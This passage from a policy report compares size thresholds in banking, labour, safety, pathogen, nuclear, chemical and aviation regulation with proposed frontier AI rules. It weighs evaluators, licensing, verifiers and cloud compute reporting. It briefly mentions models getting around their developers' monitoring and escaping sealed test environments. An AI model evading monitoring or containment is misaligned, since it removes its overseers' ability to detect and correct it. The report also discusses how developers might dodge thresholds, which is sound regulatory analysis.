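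How much the lighter rules mattered is disputed. According to the review, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient. The claim about a change in supervisors' attitudes is vaguer. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's most interesting conclusions also its most "nebulous". Barr also had some stake in the conclusion, since he took office in 2022, had not written the 2019 rules, and used the review to signal tighter ones for medium-sized banks.

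Tailoring probably contributed to SVB's failure. SVB was never exempt from supervision, and the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* acknowledges that it faced heightened standards because of its size. Supervisors had seen some of its weaknesses and had the power to act, so a stricter tier would have helped only if they had acted. But there was no similar bank under the old rules to compare SVB with, so nobody can settle the question the way Iliev could settle his.

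Barr had asked the reviewers to look in particular at the rules for fast-growing firms, according to the Federal Reserve. The 2019 rules set a bank's tier by its average size over four quarters, so a bank that grew very quickly was judged by its earlier, smaller size. California's test for AI developers is also based on the past, in this case the previous calendar year, and a frontier developer can grow faster than SVB did.

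Congress had treated a bank of SVB's size as less of a threat to the rest of the system, but for a few days in March 2023 its failure endangered other banks. Signature Bank failed two days after SVB, and the government guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit.

### Counting employees

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council (a body that represents staff) with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the labour ministry monthly details of every employment contract. Laying off ten or more people also becomes more expensive.

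In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records for 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same headcount two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Productivity was unusually high among firms just below 50 employees, which suggests that some of the firms holding back should have grown.

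Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, a firm that grows past 49 staff expands to at least about 59, because the gain from adding only a few workers would not cover the cost of the duties. They estimated the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, with most of it falling on workers. The estimates are sensitive to how quickly returns are assumed to diminish as a firm grows, and plausible values gave a tax of between 0.7% and 5.9%.

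Nearly all of the compliance cost grew with the number of staff. The estimated fixed cost was slightly negative, perhaps because firms learned something useful about themselves from the paperwork. This goes against the usual argument for exempting small firms, which is based on fixed costs. The finding probably doesn't apply to frontier AI, because the cost of testing a model depends little on headcount.

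A headcount threshold would also be unusually easy for an AI developer to stay under. Garicano and colleagues note that firms can respond to a tax on staff by having people work longer hours, hiring more skilled people or using more machines. A developer with 49 staff could run another few hundred AI agents instead of hiring a fiftieth person.

American workplace safety law exempts employers with ten or fewer staff from keeping the routine log of injuries and illnesses that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires of larger employers in most industries. Exempt employers must still keep the workplace safe, report a death within eight hours, and report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours. The government can order any exempt employer to keep the log for a year, which lets statisticians include small firms in their surveys.

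OSHA counts the whole company's staff at their highest number in the previous calendar year, so an employer cannot qualify for the exemption by being small on a particular day. California's lower tier for frontier developers is similar to OSHA's exemption in that it requires incident reports but little routine paperwork. However, a developer may not notice that its model has got around its monitoring, whereas an employer with eight staff will certainly know when a worker has lost a finger.

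### Why the exemptions were tolerable

In most of these cases, the measure that exempts a firm also limits the damage it can do:

| Exempt or lightly regulated firm | Measure of size | Who is mainly at risk | Does the measure cap the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company under $75 million | Value of outsiders' shares | Outside shareholders | Yes, since they can lose only what their shares are worth |
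| Bank between $100 billion and $250 billion | Assets | Depositors, the insurance fund, other banks | Only if the panic does not spread |
| French firm with 49 staff | Headcount | Its workers | Yes |
| American employer with ten staff | Headcount | Its workers | Mostly, though an explosion can reach the neighbours |
| Developer A in California | Revenue | The public | No |

Silicon Valley Bank shows that lighter rules for a mid-sized firm can be risky when harm could spread beyond the firm's own customers and owners.

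Most of these regulators still get some information about the firms they exempt. Small listed companies publish audited accounts and their managers' assessment of their controls, and evidence from McCallen and her co-authors suggests that the self-assessment provides much of the useful information. Exempt employers must still report deaths to OSHA. Regulators get much less information about frontier AI developers. California may hear from A only after a serious incident, and B does not have to report to any American regulator.

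### Could an AI developer hold itself below a line?

A developer would seldom gain from holding its sales just below California's $500 million threshold. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year, the round figure used earlier, and the developer keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $10 million of extra sales to pay for compliance. Only a developer that could sell between $500 million and $510 million therefore has a reason to hold sales down, and one whose sales double every year passes through that range in about ten days. A French firm growing by two people a year, by contrast, could stay at 49 employees for a long time.

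Delay could widen the range considerably. If an audit also held up the next model and cost the developer $50 million in profit, the developer would want to stay small until it could sell $610 million, which would take about three and a half months at the same growth rate. Because California counts revenue by calendar year, a company could cover a gap like this by sending its December invoices in January. The SEC's experience suggests that some firms would do this, though the FRONTIER Act's rolling 36-month total would make it harder.

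The easier way to stay exempt is to have no revenue at all, as A does. French firms at 49 staff give up output to stay at that size, and listed companies near $75 million took on debt or cut investment. A gives up nothing it wanted, because its investors are paying for a stronger model and can wait for sales. It would not show up as bunching either, since it is far below the threshold. Even once it had a product, A could let people use the model for free, or supply a partner in exchange for shares or computing time and argue over whether that counts as revenue.

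A spending threshold is harder to avoid. To get under the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, A would have to halve its spending. Its training run alone would use at least half of that $1 billion, so it would have to settle for a weaker model or cut nearly everything else. Getting under the threshold only on paper, by having an investor buy the chips and lend them to A, would cost less. This resembles the swap of shares for debt that Ewens and colleagues found.

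For a company much larger than A, the compute threshold may be the most tempting one to stay under. A company with billions in sales that planned a run of 1.05×10^26 operations could stop at 9.9×10^25, just under California's threshold. It would use about 6% less compute, lose hardly any capability, and avoid both tiers of duties.

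## Sectors where duties follow the hazard

American law puts duties on anyone who keeps live anthrax bacteria, however few people they employ or however little they sell. Such duties are hazard-based, meaning that they depend on what a person or firm holds or does, regardless of size. The rules for radioactive material, dangerous chemicals and small aircraft operators work in much the same way. In each case the regulator has had to decide what to require of people and firms with hardly any staff.

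### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates listed bacteria, viruses and toxins that could severely harm public health. Its central rule, *Registration and related security risk assessments*, forbids any "individual or entity" from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate, unless an exemption applies. A scientist working alone therefore needs a certificate, just as a university does.

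The certificate comes with many duties. Counsel Stack's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a reprint of the regulations, has headings for security, biosafety, incident response, training, limits on who may have access, and restricted experiments. A laboratory needs federal approval before it begins a restricted experiment, such as making an agent resistant to the drugs that treat it.

Each registered organisation must also name a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance. According to the text on FindLaw, the drafters expected most registrants to be organisations but also provided for individuals. An individual who registers becomes the Responsible Official for their own work. Federal inspectors can still check such a scientist, but nobody inside the laboratory does, which is the weakness developer C would have.

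The program has no lighter version for small laboratories, and its stricter tier depends on which agent a laboratory holds. The rules exempt small amounts of toxins, which cannot reproduce, but a registered laboratory must comply however little toxin it has at the time. Bacteria have no minimum quantity because a few living cells can grow into any amount.

### Radioactive material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses radioactive material by type, quantity and use, and its fees follow the same categories. For one kind of irradiator, a machine that exposes goods to radiation, eCFR's *Annual fees* lists a 2025 charge of $13,400 if the sources total up to 10,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) and $113,800 if they total more. A firm that uses a radioactive source to check welds for cracks pays $31,700 if it works at no more than five locations.

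Small firms pay much lower annual fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) caps the annual fee at $5,800 per category for a non-manufacturing business with average receipts of up to $8 million, and at $1,100 if its receipts are under $555,000. For manufacturers the caps depend on staff numbers, and the lower cap applies to firms with fewer than 35 employees. A weld inspector with $500,000 of receipts pays about 3% of the full fee but needs the same licence as a larger firm using the same source.

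Using revenue and headcount to set fees is crude but not very dangerous. If the Commission licensed AI developers and did not class them as manufacturers, developer A, which has spent $2 billion and has no sales, would pay $1,100 a year. That would be absurd, but the public would lose only the rest of the fee. The Commission estimates that this fee relief will cost $10.4 million in total for 2026, about 1% of its budget, and does not recover this from other licensees.

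The Commission charges designers of advanced reactors, many of them start-ups, $154 for each hour of its staff's time instead of $337. Since October 2026 it has also capped the total. For a licence to build and run a reactor with no earlier approvals, the cap is $14.6 million for an advanced design and $30.1 million for others.

Some commenters feared that staff would become reluctant to work on reviews that might exceed a cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed and said it would finish such reviews without charging applicants for the excess, unless the applicant had caused it. The caps are too new to show whether the commenters were right.

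### Hazardous chemicals

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program for sites that could release dangerous chemicals into their surroundings. The program lists toxic and flammable substances and sets a threshold quantity for each. A site that holds at least that much of a listed substance must work out its worst-case release, compile a five-year accident history, prepare for emergencies and file a plan with the EPA at least every five years. Most of these sites must also run an accident prevention programme.

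A site's prevention duties depend on its program level. Level 1 is for processes whose worst release would not affect the public and which have had no serious off-site accident in five years. Level 3 requires the fullest prevention programme and is for processes in ten listed industries or covered by OSHA's chemical process rules. All other processes fall into Level 2, which requires a streamlined version. The levels don't depend on the number of employees, so a ten-person depot beside a school can face stricter requirements than a larger depot in a desert.

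The requirements for covered sites have changed with each administration. According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), the EPA cut back its 2017 requirements in 2019, restored and expanded many of them in 2024, and has now proposed changes in 14 areas. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists the analysis of safer technologies among the provisions that would change. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) projected a final rule later in the year.

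### Aircraft operators with one pilot

The aviation rule is the closest of the four to a frontier safety framework. It requires a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, reducing them and checking that the fixes worked. American airlines already had to have one, and the Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to all commuter, charter and air-tour operators and some manufacturers. NBAA (2024), the trade association for business aviation, counted almost 1,850 charter and commuter operators and more than 700 air-tour providers.

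Some of these operators consist of one pilot with one aircraft. NATA's *Member Update* (2024) reports that the FAA accepted that parts of its proposal were impractical or illogical when a single pilot does everything. The final rule lifts thirteen requirements for such a pilot, according to *Single Pilot SMS Concerns*. One is confidential hazard reporting, since a pilot working alone has nobody to report to (Gilbert, 2024, *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators*). The pilot must still comply with the rest of the rule.

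The FAA set this threshold very low, with exceptions only for a pilot who is the sole person doing everything that safe flight requires. In answers to common questions, the FAA (2025) says that a single-pilot operator with several employees must meet all the applicable requirements. Under that approach, developer C, with six staff, would have to keep a confidential channel even though the founders could guess who had used it. A one-person threshold is easy to check, but it keeps some duties that do little for a team of three or six.

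The FAA also gave small operators more time to comply. Its *Significant Part 5 Changes* records an extension from 24 to 36 months, so charter operators have until 28 May 2027 to declare that they comply. Nobody yet knows whether the smaller ones will run real safety systems or just buy standard paperwork.

### The West Fertilizer explosion

The West Fertilizer Company mixed and sold fertiliser to farmers in West, Texas. It had about 15 employees (Moure-Eraso, 2013, *Testimony of Rafael Moure-Eraso, Ph.D*), the same number as developer B. Moure-Eraso chaired the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

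On the evening of 17 April 2013 a fire broke out in the West Fertilizer Company's warehouse, where 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, lay in wooden bins. About twenty minutes after the first reports, some 30 tons exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) found that the blast killed twelve emergency responders and three members of the public. Hospitals treated more than 260 people, and the blast damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site.

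Several sets of rules could have prevented the disaster or reduced the damage:

| Rule | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| OSHA's process safety standard, for ammonium nitrate | The chemical was not on OSHA's list |
| OSHA's process safety standard, for ammonia | The firm held over three times the threshold but was exempt as a retailer |
| EPA's Risk Management Program | It covered the firm's ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list |
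| OSHA's explosives standard | It applied, but OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985 |
| Homeland Security's rules against theft and sabotage | They applied, but the firm never filed the required form |
| Fire code | Neither the state nor the county had adopted one |

None of these rules exempted the firm for having only 15 employees. OSHA's list omitted ammonium nitrate, which the Board considered an oversight. The explosives standard did cover fertiliser, but few people in the industry knew this, partly because of the standard's name. In 1997 The Fertilizer Institute, a trade body, told the EPA that the standard did not apply to sites without explosives. The firm held up to 60 times the amount that triggered the Homeland Security form, but the department did not know it had any. The only size limit in this case applied to local governments. Moure-Eraso noted that Texas law bars most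 smaller rural counties from adopting a fire code. The firm's county was allowed to adopt one but had not.

The firm's other main hazard was ammonia, a toxic gas stored as a liquid under pressure. The EPA program covered its ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate, although the same few people handled both on the same site. After inspectors cited the firm over its ammonia in 2004 and 2006, it drew up a safety plan and began maintenance and inspection programmes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that employees and firefighters knew much more about the dangers of ammonia than about the dangers of ammonium nitrate. The volunteers who went to the fire probably did not know that ammonium nitrate could explode.

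One case with two chemicals is weak evidence, but it suggests that a firm of 15 people can respond to a safety duty when someone tells it the duty exists.

Liability gave the firm little reason to be careful. Insured losses came to about $230 million, but the firm had only $1 million of cover and filed for bankruptcy. One insurer had dropped it a few years earlier for leaving safety problems unfixed, and the next seems never to have inspected the site itself. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer checks how careful the firm is, as Shavell's model assumes, and this firm could change insurers.

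### What small firms are spared

Where these four sectors give small operators relief, it takes the form of lower fees, more time to comply or simpler procedures. The weld inspector pays a lower fee but still needs the licence, and the lone pilot doesn't need the reporting channel but still has to look for hazards. Pathogen laboratories get no relief for being small. By contrast, the financial rules described earlier often removed a whole duty below a threshold.

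OSHA's exemption for retailers does not follow this pattern. The process safety standard requires a site to analyse its hazards, train its staff, investigate incidents and audit itself. OSHA wrote the exemption with petrol stations in mind, but later told inspectors to exempt any site that earned more than half its income from selling directly to end users, including farmers who bought ammonia by the tank. By the fertiliser industry's count, this exempted more than 3,800 depots from the standard. The exemption was based on the type of customer, but for local depots like West Fertilizer it worked much like a size exemption, and it removed the core duty along with the paperwork.

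In July 2015 OSHA narrowed the exemption so that the standard would apply to such depots. The Agricultural Retailers Association objected that the standard was "a regulation designed for manufacturing" and that applying it to retailers would cost more than $100 million without making anyone safer, according to Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal Report Released on West Fertilizer Explosion*. Spread over 3,800 depots, that is about $26,000 each. In September 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the change because OSHA had not gone through a formal rulemaking.

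The standard might not have saved anyone in West. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that a proper analysis of the ammonia hazards would probably have shown how close the ammonia tanks were to the ammonium nitrate, and might have led the firm to learn that the ammonium nitrate could explode. But the firm had already reviewed its ammonia hazards for the EPA in 2011. That review listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion. The industry also had a fair point about the ammonia tanks, which withstood the blast.

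In a smaller counterexample, the Department of Homeland Security gave farmers an extension in 2008 for reporting the chemicals they used. The extension depended on what the holder did with the chemical, just as the retail exemption depended on the holder's customers. Neither was based on staff numbers, but both relieved many small holders of a duty that the quantity on site would otherwise have triggered.

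Exemptions explain only part of what went wrong in West. A hazard-based duty can cover many small holders, and the regulator has to find and visit them. In the United States, 1,351 sites reported holding ammonium nitrate above the Homeland Security thresholds in 2014, and a site that failed to report, like West Fertilizer, could remain unknown to the department for years. If a law gave safety duties to every team like C, the regulator would have to find far more than 1,351 holders, and most would have no warehouse to inspect.

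### What the hazard would be in AI

Lawmakers who wanted to copy these rules for AI would have to define the hazard. It could be a model's weights, an ability the model has shown in tests, or a large training run.

A duty on weights would resemble the rules for pathogens. Anyone who held the weights of a dangerous model would have to register, guard the weights and report any theft. This would cover A from the day its model was finished, even if it never sold anything or let an outsider use the model. It would also cover B and D, and perhaps the cloud companies that stored the weights for them.

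A possession duty is hard to apply to C, which downloaded its starting model for free, because everyone else who downloaded that model would also be a holder. The program for pathogens can register every laboratory because few people have anthrax. A registry for a popular open-weight model would have to cover everyone who had downloaded it, including students and hobbyists, and many holders would never register. A possession duty would therefore work well for weights that a developer keeps private but badly for published weights.

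Duties that follow a tested capability would resemble the pathogen rules for hospitals. A hospital laboratory may find a listed agent in a patient's sample without having meant to hold one. It does not need a certificate if it reports the find, keeps the sample secure, and destroys the agent or passes it to a registered laboratory within seven days of identifying it. Similarly, a law could start B's duties on the day a test showed that its model could help someone make a weapon.

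The hospital, however, tests the sample because a doctor wants to treat the patient. B has no such reason to run a weapons test, so the law would also have to require the test.

Treating a large training run as the hazard would resemble the EPA's threshold quantities, with operations in place of pounds. It would also resemble the rule on restricted experiments, since the duty could begin before the work did. But like any compute threshold, it would miss C and perhaps B.

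### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators can list a pathogen or a chemical by name because scientists already know what it does, but the lists still have gaps. Ammonium nitrate killed at least 500 people at Oppau, Germany, in 1921 and at least 500 more at Texas City in 1947. The EPA still left it and other unstable chemicals off its list in 1994 because the agency lacked a technical basis for estimating how far the damage would spread. OSHA considered adding ammonium nitrate to its own list in the late 1990s but dropped the idea, citing limited resources. The EPA did list the most powerful explosives, but removed them in 1998 to settle a challenge from their manufacturers.

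An AI regulator would have a harder task than the EPA had. Ammonium nitrate is the same substance in every warehouse, though heat and contamination make it more likely to explode. Each new model is different, and its developer may not know what it can do until somebody tests it. Another team can then give it new skills by fine-tuning. The EPA set its threshold for explosives by calculating how much would produce a lethal blast 100 metres away. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation of how much a given model would help someone trying to build a weapon.

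Physical hazards also allow simple precautions that need almost no staff. Western Australia requires a store of more than 10 tonnes of ammonium nitrate to stand at least 240 metres from homes, unless the owner accepts limits on quantity or other conditions. The explosion in West, Texas, killed two people in an apartment building about 140 metres from the plant. Distance protects neighbours however many people the owner employs, but it can't protect people from a model they use over the internet. The nearest equivalent is a sealed test environment, which has already failed at several large companies.

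The main difference is that anyone with the weights can copy them. A thief who does so leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would a missing drum of chemicals. A model with 400 billion parameters, the size of Arcee's, takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on a portable drive, and copying it takes under two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

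Bacteria, like model weights, can be reproduced, but growing them takes equipment and skill, and a laboratory can destroy its stock. A fertiliser depot's duties end when it sells the last of its stock. If B published its weights and then learned from a test that the model could help somebody make a weapon, deleting its own copies would not make the published ones any safer. A duty to guard the weights would have to apply to B before publication, when only its 15 staff and its cloud provider could carry it out.

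## Ways to write duties that a small team could meet

B's 15 staff can't test their own model impartially or watch their machines all night, but other people could do both for them. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to arrange this, and they differ in who pays and which developers they reach:

| Design | Who pays | A: 40 staff, 3×10^26 | B: 15 staff, 4×10^25 | C: 6 staff, adapts a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
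| Government evaluators | Taxpayers, or a levy on AI spending | Works | Works if the threshold is low enough | Too many teams to test |
| Approval before release | Developer, mostly through delay | Works, unless A never releases | Works if the threshold is low enough | Too many teams to test |
| Private verifiers | Developer, or a levy | Works | Works, best with a levy | Too expensive |
| Reports by cloud companies | Cloud companies and their customers | Reveals the training run | Reveals it if the rule counts chip-hours | Reveals nothing |
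| More time to comply | The public, through added risk | Safe for paperwork only | Safe for paperwork only | Safe for paperwork only |
| Tests by the publisher of open weights | Publisher | Applies if A publishes | Applies if B publishes | Works for most adaptations |

### Government evaluators

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from frontier developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also give officials an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies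 and test each model before its release or internal use, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

Testing before internal use matters most for A, which may never release its best model. The design also spares small teams most of the work. B would not need staff who could run a weapons test, and the people judging the results would not have built the model. Hosting six evaluators would still take about 8% of B's working time.

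The sponsors did not say in their November announcement which developers the bill would cover. If it used the same threshold as the other American bills, 10^26 operations, the evaluators would go to A but not to B.

The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into them. Such a limit could restrict small teams more than D. If each developer could at most double its training compute each year, D could go from 10^27 operations to 2×10^27, while a start-up that wanted a tenfold increase, as SSI does, would have to wait more than three years. A limit set as an absolute amount would avoid this.

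CAISI could also set a minimum level of human oversight, a duty that would treat small and large developers alike. Suppose it required ten minutes of human review per AI agent per week. If B ran 600 agents, the reviews would take 100 hours a week, the full-time work of two and a half of its 15 people. D would need the same share of its staff if it ran as many agents per person.

The main objection to government testing is the cost to the state. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At the earlier price of $25,000 a month per evaluator, half of that budget would pay for 83 projects as large as Apollo's at OpenAI, enough for the big companies and several dozen teams like A and B. Testing a thousand teams like C the same way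 would cost $600 million.

The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that a rule delaying releases until the government has tested them has force only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch, but this argument weakens as small teams join them.

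A levy could cover the cost. If developers paid 0.5% of their yearly AI spending, D would pay $25 million, A about $3.3 million, and B about $150,000 if its money lasted three years. Levies from four companies of D's size would fund CAISI at the level in the June draft. A would pay despite having no sales, because the levy is based on spending.

The United States and Britain already have government testing, but developers can decline it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The 30-day review in President Trump's June order is also voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A and B might well accept free expert testing, since they would struggle to do it themselves. But a team that suspects its model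 is dangerous, and has no other product, has the least reason to volunteer.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification bodies would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

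In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called for a law requiring independent monitors at "all companies". In his announcement of the bill, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. B's model is dangerous, but by training compute it is not among the most advanced, so a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would let B release it without approval.

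Officials can use an emergency order to stop a developer only after they discover a danger, whereas a licence requirement makes the developer wait until someone has checked for danger. Licensing suits small teams because officials are less likely to be watching them. It suits open-weight models even better because no later order can recall published weights. However, a licence that applies only to releases would not affect A if it kept its model in-house.

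Critics of licensing object to the delay. A spends about $56 million a month, so it could survive a month's wait, especially since its staff would already be working on the next model. B could run out of money while waiting. Evaluators could shorten the wait by starting their tests during training, which Apollo recommends for other reasons.

A deadline for the regulator would also help, but the law has to say what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would let untested models through when the regulator was overworked, and automatic refusal could bankrupt a small team because the regulator was slow. One compromise would let the developer sell access to the model after the deadline but not publish the weights until the tests were finished. The developer could still switch off the service if the tests found a problem.

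### Private verifiers and shared services

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify frontier developers. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so one might offer cheap certification designed for companies of 15 people.

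Protection from lawsuits is worth least to developers that are judgment-proof. Suppose certification costs $600,000 a year and there is a 1% yearly chance that misuse of a developer's model causes $1 billion of harm. The protection would be worth $10 million a year to D, which could pay the full $1 billion. It would be worth $900,000 to B while B had its $90 million, but only $100,000 once B had spent all but $10 million on its model, so B would have a reason to join at the start and leave just as its model was finished. It would be worth $30,000 to C, so C would never join.

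Small teams might join for other reasons, since customers or investors may insist on a certificate, and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins. But a legislature that wants B certified probably has to make certification compulsory.

Verifiers may also be too lenient towards the companies that pay them. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would stop a developer from buying a particular result, but not from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A simpler remedy is for the regulator to assign the verifier and pay it from a levy, which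 would also solve B's problem of affording one.

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes" (quoted in Capitol Releases). This could mean that verifiers pay part of the damages when a model they carelessly approved causes harm, which would help when the developer can't afford to pay for the harm. But verifiers would then charge small teams more or turn them away.

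A regulator could also publish a standard safety framework for small teams to adopt. Drafting a framework is the easy part, so a template would be most useful if it supplied what a small team lacks. It could forbid release without an outside evaluator's consent and name a law firm to receive complaints. C could adopt such a template in a day, but without the evaluator and the law firm it would be the kind of standard paperwork that small charter airlines may end up buying.

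Developers could share some security work. In July 2026 Schiff and three other members of Congress introduced a bill that would let AI developers exchange information about security threats, including foreign attempts to copy their models by distillation, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). The bill has safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. Ball thinks that developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety research directly, so a third party has to mediate.

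B would learn about an attack on D before the same attackers reached B, but its one security engineer would still have to act on the warning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company then met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders. If the large companies could not meet it with their own security departments, B is unlikely to meet it with shared warnings.

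Training in a heavily guarded shared facility would protect B better. Belfield suggests concentrating frontier training runs in such facilities, as part of a joint project between the United States and its allies. A small team could then rent protection that it could not build itself, but a single break-in could expose several developers' weights.

### Reports from cloud companies

A cloud company knows when a small team starts a large training run, even if the team has no compliance staff. Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on computing clusters that had fast connections between their chips and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, as Ansari recounts. It also required American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers.

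A threshold on cluster size is a poor way to find small teams. About 44,000 of the chips Reflection used would reach the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second at peak speed. At the pace of Beam's pretraining, they would complete 10^26 operations in 84 days. A cluster of 37,000 chips would fall below the threshold and complete the same number of operations in 100 days.

Ansari describes a better proposal from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Cloud companies would add up the chip-hours each customer used and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A rule could require a report at 12 million chip-hours, the fewest that could reach 10^26 operations. At Beam's efficiency, A's run takes 267 million chip-hours and B's takes 36 million, so the cloud company would report both. The rule covers B because the cloud company has to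 assume that customers might run their chips at perfect efficiency. C could afford at most 1.5 million chip-hours, so the cloud company would never report it.

Cloud companies could also ask who owns a customer and what it wants the chips for. That would expose an investor who rents chips on a small team's behalf.

A team that wanted to hide could split its work among cloud companies. If B spread its run over four of them, each would count only 9 million chip-hours, so a regulator would have to combine their figures. Reports from cloud companies would also miss developers that own their chips and customers of foreign clouds that don't report.

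The strongest objection is surveillance, because many large customers run finished models or do scientific work and never train a frontier model. Software can tell AI training from other work by how much power and network capacity the work uses, and Ansari cites a test in which the software was right 95% of the time across ten model designs. But if 50 of a cloud company's 1,000 large customers were training models and the software was wrong about 5% of each group, it would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 48 of the other 950. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a run is split across cloud companies.

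Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also build their own models, so asking customers about their plans could reveal a rival's strategy to them. A law could reduce this risk by having cloud companies send the regulator only identities and totals, and by barring them from using the information themselves. Belfield describes a scheme that would reveal even less, in which an auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the computation itself.

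Counters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

Belfield assumed that no start-up could raise the money for a frontier training run, so regulating such runs would mean regulating the very largest technology companies and their partners. He conceded that his proposals would be less compelling if this assumption failed, for instance because of better algorithms. SSI's $7 billion of funding already casts doubt on it. Still, reporting by cloud companies would work for A as well as for D, because it does not depend on how many people a customer employs. The reports would only help the regulator decide where to look, and somebody would still have to test the models.

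### Time to comply

Small teams need time to hire an auditor or set up monitoring, so many laws give firms a grace period. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows 90 days after a developer enters a heavier tier, and small charter airlines got 36 months to set up their safety systems. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

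If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of the duties would begin in July 2028. By then, if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a team could match B's model with about a fifth of the operations, for $15 million to $30 million at Beam's efficiency. A new company that worked as fast as Thinking Machines could build two models before the duties applied. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some people expect AI to be able to train its own successor as early as next summer.

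A grace period that starts when a firm crosses a threshold works well if the danger grows gradually. A bank that has just passed $100 billion in assets is much like it was a year earlier. But A's first large training run takes it from almost nothing to 3×10^26 operations, so its model may be about as dangerous as D's on the first day that A's duties apply.

Lawmakers could start the grace period earlier. On 37,000 chips, A's run would take about 300 days at Beam's pace. If a 90-day grace period began on the first day of training, A would have to comply about seven months before the model was finished. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run begins, and the grace period could start with that notice.

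Lawmakers could also set different deadlines for different duties. A published framework, an annual audit and regular summaries could wait a year without much harm. Protecting the weights and having outsiders test the model can't wait, because nobody can undo a theft or a release. For these duties, the law could set a small team no fixed deadline but bar it from releasing the model or using it internally until it had met them. The team would bear the cost of any delay, which is hard on a company with little money but fairer than making the public bear the risk.

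### Who answers for an adapted open-weight model

One developer trained and published the original model, C adapted it, and a website or cloud company then distributed C's version or ran it for customers. A law could place duties on the publisher, the adapter or the host.

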